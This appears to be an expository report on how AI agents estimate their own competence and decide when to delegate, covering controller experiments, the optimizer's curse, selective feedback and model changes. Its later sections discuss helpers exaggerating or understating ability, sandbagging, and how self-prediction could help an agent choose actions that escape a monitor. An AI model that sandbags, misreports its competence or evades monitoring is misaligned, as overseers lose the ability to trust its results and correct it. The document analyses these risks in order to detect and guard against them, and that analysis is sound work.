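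Handing over more decisions can also stop an agent from doing what it would have got right. In *When Jev Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) let Jev take over selected decisions from six language models. GPT-5.4 mini completed 79.85% of tasks in a text-based household game alone, and 89.55% when Jev chose where to search. The rate rose to 97.01% when Jev also chose what to do with an object in hand, but fell to 82.09% when Jev instead decided whether to pick objects up.

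One task was to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp. When Jev chose only where to search, the agent went to the desk, took the clock and switched on the lamp, finishing in three steps. When Jev also controlled picking things up, the agent reached the same desk and proposed to take the clock, but Jev gave a probability of 0.46 to picking it up and 0.54 to taking nothing, so the software replaced the action with another look around. Jev blocked all 14 attempts, and the run ended at the 50-step limit. A small error in one probability made the whole run fail because Jev could veto the action and made the same error each time.

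Delegating decisions helped GPT-5.4 mini because it had often made bad ones, such as trying to clean a knife before going to the sink. GPT-6.1 Sol already completed every task, so Jev could not improve its success rate. With Jev choosing where to search, Sol used 105,000 tokens per task instead of 65,000.

Checks on finished work showed a similar pattern in spreadsheet tasks. Jev's verification raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 60.0% to 66.4% but lowered the rates of the other five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, which fell from 87.9% to 81.1%. In one case, Jev rejected a sheet with cells that were meant to be blank, and Sol filled them with the word "Keep". Having the models verify their own work also helped GPT-5.4 mini and hurt the other five, so the problem is not specific to Jev.

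The earlier formula for teams applies to checks too, with *f* the share of failures rescued, *g* the share of successes spoiled and *P* the success rate without the check:

value of the check = (*B* + *L*) × [*f*(1 − *P*) − *gP*] − cost of the check.

With *f* = 0.35 and *g* = 0.125, the bracket is positive only if *P* is below about 0.74. These values, chosen to fit the results for GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6.1 Sol, also predict a loss for each of the other four models. The real fractions surely differ between models, but the formula explains why a controller that helps a weak agent can make results worse when the company upgrades to a better one.

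Some apparent benefits of a controller come from other changes made along with it. GPT-5.4 mini answered 20 of 133 questions about documents correctly, and 29 when Wu and colleagues added Jev's verification and a step that recomputed the answer in code. With the code step alone, it answered 28 correctly.

*General Decision Models (2026)* describes another drawback, in simulated customer-service tasks. When Jev chose the agent's actions, the typical conversation was faster, but fewer conversations succeeded and the slowest ones took longer. A poor early choice can add more time over the remaining turns than many quick decisions save.

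### Whether the agent needs an explicit estimate

An agent can choose the best option without estimating a number for any of them. In the repair example, where the stronger model succeeds 90% of the time for a fee of 25, the agent only has to recognize whether *p* is above or below 0.767. It doesn't need to distinguish a *p* of 0.5 from a *p* of 0.6, because it should delegate in both cases. Training on outcomes can focus on which side of the threshold a repair falls. It might also use information inside the model that the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect.

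An estimate of *p* becomes useful when conditions change. If the fee rises from 25 to 60, the threshold falls from 0.767 to 0.533. An agent that has an estimate of *p* = 0.6 can immediately switch from delegating to attempting. A policy trained only at the old fee has no basis for switching, and may never have learned to distinguish 0.5 from 0.6. The same problem arises if the stronger model improves or the penalty for a mistake rises.

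A designer could vary the fees and stakes in training and state them in the prompt. A policy that chose correctly at every fee would contain an implicit estimate of *p*. Anyone could recover that estimate by offering the agent the same repair at different fees. If the agent stopped delegating at a fee of 50, its implied *p* would be 0.6.

An explicit estimate is also easier to correct. Because Jev reports probabilities, Vats could see that runs Jev rated below 0.5 were right 79% of the time. An operator can substitute 0.79 for those estimates to decide whether a check is worthwhile. If a check costs 2 cents, rescues one failure in ten and never spoils a correct result, it is worthwhile only when a failure costs more than about $0.95. An operator who finds that SearchSwarm's main agent delegates too much can see what the delegation costs but has no estimate to adjust, and may have to retrain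 the model.

An explicit estimate is of little use if the controller ignores the stakes, as MetaCogAgent does. None of these experiments compares a learned policy with an explicit estimate on the same tasks, so the choice depends mostly on the kind of work the agent will do. A research service that answers similar questions at steady prices can reasonably rely on a learned policy. A coding agent that repairs both test scripts and payment systems needs the estimate more, because the right threshold differs between the two jobs.

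## How choices go wrong even when estimates are calibrated

An agent whose estimates matched its results on past tasks can still choose badly, because acting on the estimates can itself make them misleading.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three helpers are each worth 60 to an agent, but its estimate for each is off by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10. The errors average zero, so none of the estimates is biased. But the agent picks the helper with the highest estimate, which is usually too high. The highest estimate averages about 68.5, so the agent expects about 8.5 more than it gets on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that people who take uncertain estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest one should expect to be disappointed in this way. With 30 equally good helpers, the overestimate would average about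 20.

The choice does no harm here, because the helpers are equally good. The agent loses when an inflated estimate beats an option whose value it knows. If restoring last week's version were certain to be worth 65, the agent would hire a helper about two thirds of the time and lose 5 each time. In corrected simulations from 2007, Smith and Winkler found that disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, so the effect is weaker when one option is clearly better than the rest.

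The standard remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average for similar options:

corrected estimate = average + *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²) × (estimate − average),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the options' true values and *e* that of the error in this estimate. Suppose helpers are worth 50 on average, with *s* = 10. A new helper has an estimate of 80, but the agent has barely tested it, so *e* is 10 and the corrected estimate is 65. A well-tested helper has an estimate of 70 with *e* = 2, which becomes about 69. The agent should choose the well-tested helper. If every estimate had the same *e*, shrinking would leave the order unchanged and would matter only for comparisons with options of known value.

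This correction requires the average, *s* and *e*, which the agent has to learn from other helpers. If those helpers are a poor guide, for example because they run on older models, the agent will shrink a good new helper's estimate too far.

Shrinking with the right numbers calibrates each estimate, but an agent that chooses the highest of several calibrated estimates can still suffer from the curse. Suppose three helpers are equally good, each with a 0.9 chance of success on easy repairs and 0.3 on hard ones, and that half of all repairs are easy. Each helper independently judges whether a repair is easy and is right 80% of the time. Each helper's calibrated estimate is then 0.78 for repairs it judges easy and 0.42 for the rest. Yet if the agent always hires the helper with the highest estimate, repairs with a winning estimate of 0.78 succeed only 70% of the time. At a fee of 25, the agent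 expects these repairs to be worth 42 on average but gets 30.

The agent went wrong by ignoring the other two estimates. When only one helper judges a repair easy, the true chance of success is 0.42. The agent should combine all three estimates, or track how often the estimates it selects turn out to be right.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the system kept the highest-scoring one if it beat the current version on a set of test questions. The researchers also scored every version on 600 other questions to estimate its real performance. With 16 test questions, the winner's real advantage over the average new version was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage. Shrinking the measured advantages brought their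 average to within 0.6 points of the real average, compared with 5.0 points without shrinking.

Over whole runs, though, an acceptance rule based on shrinkage did no better than keeping the highest-scoring version. A simpler precaution, scoring the first and latest versions on 64 fresh questions, removed the average bias from the reported improvement, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

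The curse also inflates claims about how much an agent could gain by choosing the right model for each task. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks. Picking the model with the best record on each question overstated the achievable accuracy by up to 8.7%. For example, if all 21 models had an even chance of answering a question correctly and their runs were independent, the best record would still average about 79%. After correcting for this, the researchers, most of whom work for the routing company Martian, found that perfect routing, which no real router can achieve, would cut errors by 54% on average compared with each benchmark's best model.

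Using separate data to evaluate a choice doesn't always help. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates a program that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could beat a random one. A standard method still predicted employment gains of around 60%. The paper shows that this can happen even when a model is accurate, stable and calibrated on past data. The model's errors may lie in combinations of refugee and city that were rare under the old policy, and a new policy that chooses the highest predictions will favour the combinations the model overrates.

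Bastani and colleagues recommend evaluating a policy on real results from randomly assigned cases. A policy can still be useful even if its predicted benefit is inflated. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism with the team behind one refugee-matching method, the team evaluated the method without relying on predicted outcomes and found real gains.

### Learning only from attempted tasks

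An agent can use real results to correct its estimates, but it normally sees results only for the options it takes. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025) notes the same limit for systems that choose among models, because only one model has handled each request in the deployment data it describes.

A learner that underestimates an option avoids it, so the mistake persists, whereas a learner that overestimates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the theory to learners that merely choose an option less often when they think it is worse.

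This can easily happen to the agent that switched to delegating one-hour repairs when its estimate fell from 0.89 to 0.73. Suppose its early failures were bad luck and its real chance of success is 0.85. Attempting is then worth 72.5 and delegating 60, so the agent loses 12.5 on every later repair and gets no results that could correct its estimate. Wang and colleagues claim that over-delegation stunts learning, but that is a separate problem, because this agent can already do the work.

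MetaCogAgent, which combines stated confidence with a track record, has this weakness because it updates only the record of the agent that does the task. In the earlier example, the coding agent had a success rate of 0.27 in mathematics. Under Wang and Shu's formulas, the agent would keep a mathematics task only if its stated confidence were about 0.85 or higher, so its low record could last long after it had improved.

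An agent's overly optimistic estimates of its own ability persist when it learns the right answer only for tasks it delegates. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) studies a system that either accepts a language model's answer or sends the question to a human expert. The system learns whether the model was right only when it asks the expert. If a few early results make the model look more reliable than it is, the system stops asking and never gets the feedback that would correct its estimate.

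Researchers tested a system that acts on its current averages in 100 simulated runs, each with 100,000 rounds of mathematics questions. Its extra cost compared with a policy that knows the model's true accuracy at each level of confidence averaged 1,141 and ranged from 11 to 10,658. Runs that asked the expert less often tended to do worse. A more cautious system assumed that the model was about as unreliable as the evidence plausibly allowed, so it asked more often while evidence was scarce. Its extra cost averaged 115.

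Trusting the model's raw confidence did slightly better on those questions, with an extra cost of 102, because the confidence happened to be nearly calibrated. With a larger model and medical exam questions, its extra cost was 2,579, compared with 40 for the cautious system. The cautious system is therefore useful mainly when nobody has checked whether the model's confidence is calibrated.

The general remedy is exploration: sometimes choosing an option that looks worse in order to learn about it. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) lists the usual methods, such as making an occasional random choice or treating uncertain options optimistically. For the agent with an estimate of 0.73, each exploratory attempt is worth 5.5 less than delegating, so 20 attempts lose 110 in total. Suppose those attempts would reveal the real success rate, and that there is a 30% chance that it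 is 0.85. The agent would then gain an average of 3.75 on each later repair, so exploring is worthwhile if about 30 or more similar repairs will follow.

An agent that explores by working on real systems can do damage that averages don't capture. It can instead delegate the repair as usual and also try it on a disposable copy, where a failed attempt harms nobody. This costs 5 plus the cost of checking the result.

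The agent must also account for having chosen which tasks to try. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) proposes giving every option a minimum chance of selection and dividing each result's weight by the chance that its option was selected. If the agent attempts one in 20 of the repairs it would normally delegate, each result counts 20 times. The record then represents all the repairs, but a few lucky results can distort it. The best minimum is still an open question.

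### Changes in models, tools and tasks

Companies often replace an agent's model or tools, which can make its record of past results obsolete. Suppose an agent completes half of its eight-hour tasks. If METR's recent trend continued, a model released a year later would complete about 91% of them, according to the curve used earlier. An agent using that model but relying on a record that still showed 50% would delegate nearly all of these tasks, so it would get few results that could correct the record.

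Changing how a company assigns tasks can also make accurate records misleading. Suppose again that half of all repairs are easy. The cheap agent succeeds on 90% of easy repairs and 30% of hard ones, and the stronger model on 97% and 83%. When both handle the same mix, their success rates are 60% and 90%. If the company then gives the easy repairs to the cheap agent and the hard ones to the stronger model, the rates become 90% for the cheap agent and 83% for the stronger model, even though the stronger model is still better at both kinds of repair.

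An operator who compared only these records would conclude that the cheap agent was also the better one and give it every repair. Its success rate would then fall back to 60%. Each record was accurate about the repairs that agent had done, but did not show how well the agent would do on the other's repairs.

Retraining on such records can make things worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies a lender that sees whether people repay only if it gives them a loan. In the simplest example, every applicant would repay, but the lender accepts only one of two groups. Its model has a single adjustable number, and changing it to raise one group's score lowers the other's. Retraining on the accepted group pushes this number to its limit, so the rejected group's predicted chance of repaying falls as low as the model allows.

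One proposal is to assume the worst about the missing results, within limits that the lender has reason to trust. In simulated lending, this worked almost as well as seeing every result. An agent could treat delegated repairs similarly, but it would need trustworthy limits on its chances of success. A change of model can make old limits wrong.

Evidence on language models suggests that estimates carry over only partly to new models. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) discusses routers that learn when to use the stronger of two models. These routers still worked with new pairs of models without retraining, but did worse the more the pattern of quality gaps between the two models differed from the one in training. A likely reason is that a router learns to rank requests by how much they benefit from the stronger model. If a new cheap model is somewhat better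 than the old one at everything, that ranking may still hold and the operator need only adjust the threshold. If the new model is good at different things, the router will send the wrong requests to the stronger model.

Stated confidence may adjust too little when a company changes models. The models that Suvarna and colleagues tested gave similar estimates despite very different success rates. Harder tasks can also weaken calibration, as they did for MetaCogAgent. Barkan and colleagues cite a comparison in which difficulty affected language models' calibration less than people's. These studies compare different models or tasks at one time, so they are only indirect evidence of how an upgrade affects one agent's calibration.

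Continued learning helps when changes are gradual. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a router that operators can freeze or allow to keep learning. A frozen router will become outdated, while one that keeps learning gets results only from the models it chooses. MetaCogAgent's records also adapt, but Wang and Shu acknowledge that handling agents whose abilities change remains an open problem. If an agent's success rate jumped from 0.3 to 0.9, its record would take about 15 attempts on average to pass the threshold of 0.767.

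A better approach is to label each record with the model, tools and instructions that produced it, and to treat it as weak evidence when any of them changes. The operator can then run a short standard test, as Competence-Aware Orchestration does for new models. Assigning a small share of tasks at random would also reveal changes in the work itself and allow a fair comparison between agents.

### Incentives to misreport competence

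So far, we have assumed that the agent reports its estimate honestly. But a helper has a reason to exaggerate its chance of success if it earns a fee, or to understate it if it would rather avoid the task.

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy when the score is all that is at stake. Suppose a helper believes that its chance of success is *p* and reports *r*. With the Brier score, multiplied by some amount *S*,

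expected penalty = *S* × [*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²].

Only the second term depends on the report, and it is zero when *r* = *p*. But suppose the helper also makes a profit of 10 if it wins the job, and must report at least 0.8 to win. If *p* is 0.6, exaggerating adds 0.04*S* to the expected penalty. With *S* at 100, that is 4, less than the profit, so the helper gains by lying. Preventing this lie takes an *S* of at least 250, and if *p* were 0.75 it would take 4,000. In general, the helper gains by exaggerating whenever it can win by doing so by less than √(10/*S*). A larger penalty therefore limits how much a helper will exaggerate, but a helper just below the threshold still has a reason to do so.

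This calculation assumes that the agent can score every report, including reports from helpers that don't get the job. Usually it cannot, because a helper that does no work produces no result to compare with its report. A helper can then claim to be incompetent without risk, unless the agent sometimes gives it the task anyway.

A helper that reports a zero chance of success and then fails on purpose gets a perfect Brier score, so the agent must also reward success. An honest report can still be wrong, because a scoring rule gives a helper a reason to report what it believes without giving it better evidence.

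An agent that pays a helper by results may not need the helper's report. If the helper earns 10 for a correct repair and pays 40 for a wrong one, it gains on average only when its chance of success is above 0.8. It should then decline jobs the agent would not want it to take. This works only if the helper responds to payments and can cover its losses. An overconfident helper will still accept too much work, as the models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment did.

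Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to handle because it falsifies the agent's results as well as its report. Experimenters have got language models to score below their ability, both by telling them to and by giving them a reason to avoid a high score. When an agent does this, its track record may be a poor guide to what it can do.

Poor self-knowledge makes precise sandbagging difficult. Suppose a model can answer 60 of a test's 100 questions but believes it can answer 75, and it cannot tell which ones. To score 30, it would try 40 questions and deliberately fail the rest, but it would get only about 24 right. Barkan and colleagues expect that current models' overconfidence would make them miss their target by a wide and probably detectable margin. An evaluator can detect the miss only with some idea of what the score should have been. Overconfidence offers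 less protection against a model that only wants to look weak, because it doesn't need to hit an exact score.

An operator can reduce the incentive to lie by using estimates from a source that doesn't benefit from the assignment, and by testing helpers on tasks where a good result doesn't bring more work or new restrictions. If a helper does much better on these tests than in its normal work, the operator has reason to suspect that it is deliberately underperforming.

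### Whether better self-knowledge makes agents safer

Better self-knowledge has a safety benefit, because an agent that recognizes it will probably get a repair wrong can decline the repair or ask for help before it damages anything.

The ability to predict its own failures can also help an agent do harm. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack, where a failed step can alert the defenders, so an agent that knows which steps will fail is more useful to the attacker. They raise similar concerns about an agent that tries to evade oversight or acquire resources against its operator's wishes. They suggest that current models' limited self-knowledge reduces some of these risks.

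Calibration can stop an agent from trying actions that will probably fail, but the agent also needs discrimination to find the ones that will succeed. Suppose an agent with harmful aims has 100 possible actions, of which 20 would succeed and 80 would lead to its detection. It gains as much from success as it loses from detection, so it acts whenever its estimated probability of success is above 0.5. If it estimates 0.8 for every action, it will try one at random and have an 80% chance of getting caught. If it has perfect calibration but no discrimination, it will estimate 0.2 for every action and try nothing. If it can tell the actions apart, it will choose one of the 20 that would succeed.

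Better calibration alone would therefore restrain this agent, although its operator would lose the warning of a failed attempt. Better discrimination would make it much more dangerous. Discrimination is also more valuable for ordinary work, since an operator can use past results to correct overconfidence. Developers who want agents to choose tasks well will therefore try to improve the ability that most helps a harmful agent.

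Predicting which actions will escape detection requires knowledge of the monitoring, so it is a different skill from predicting success at repairs. It is unclear how much training in one would improve the other. Barkan and colleagues propose measuring self-prediction directly on tasks where a model tries to get harmful code past a monitor, and using the results in quantitative risk models.

An operator can get some of the benefit without training the agent to predict its own success better. Software outside the agent can store its track record, estimate its chance of success and decide whether the agent may start a task. This wouldn't stop a malicious user who controls that software, or an agent that already predicts its own success well, but it gives a well-monitored coding agent little help in doing harm. The risk is greater for an agent with broad access and weak monitoring, because the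 harm from one well-chosen action could outweigh the benefit of avoiding many mistakes. Barkan and colleagues also warn that models' calibration could improve rapidly, so operators should not rely on safeguards that work only because agents misjudge their chances.
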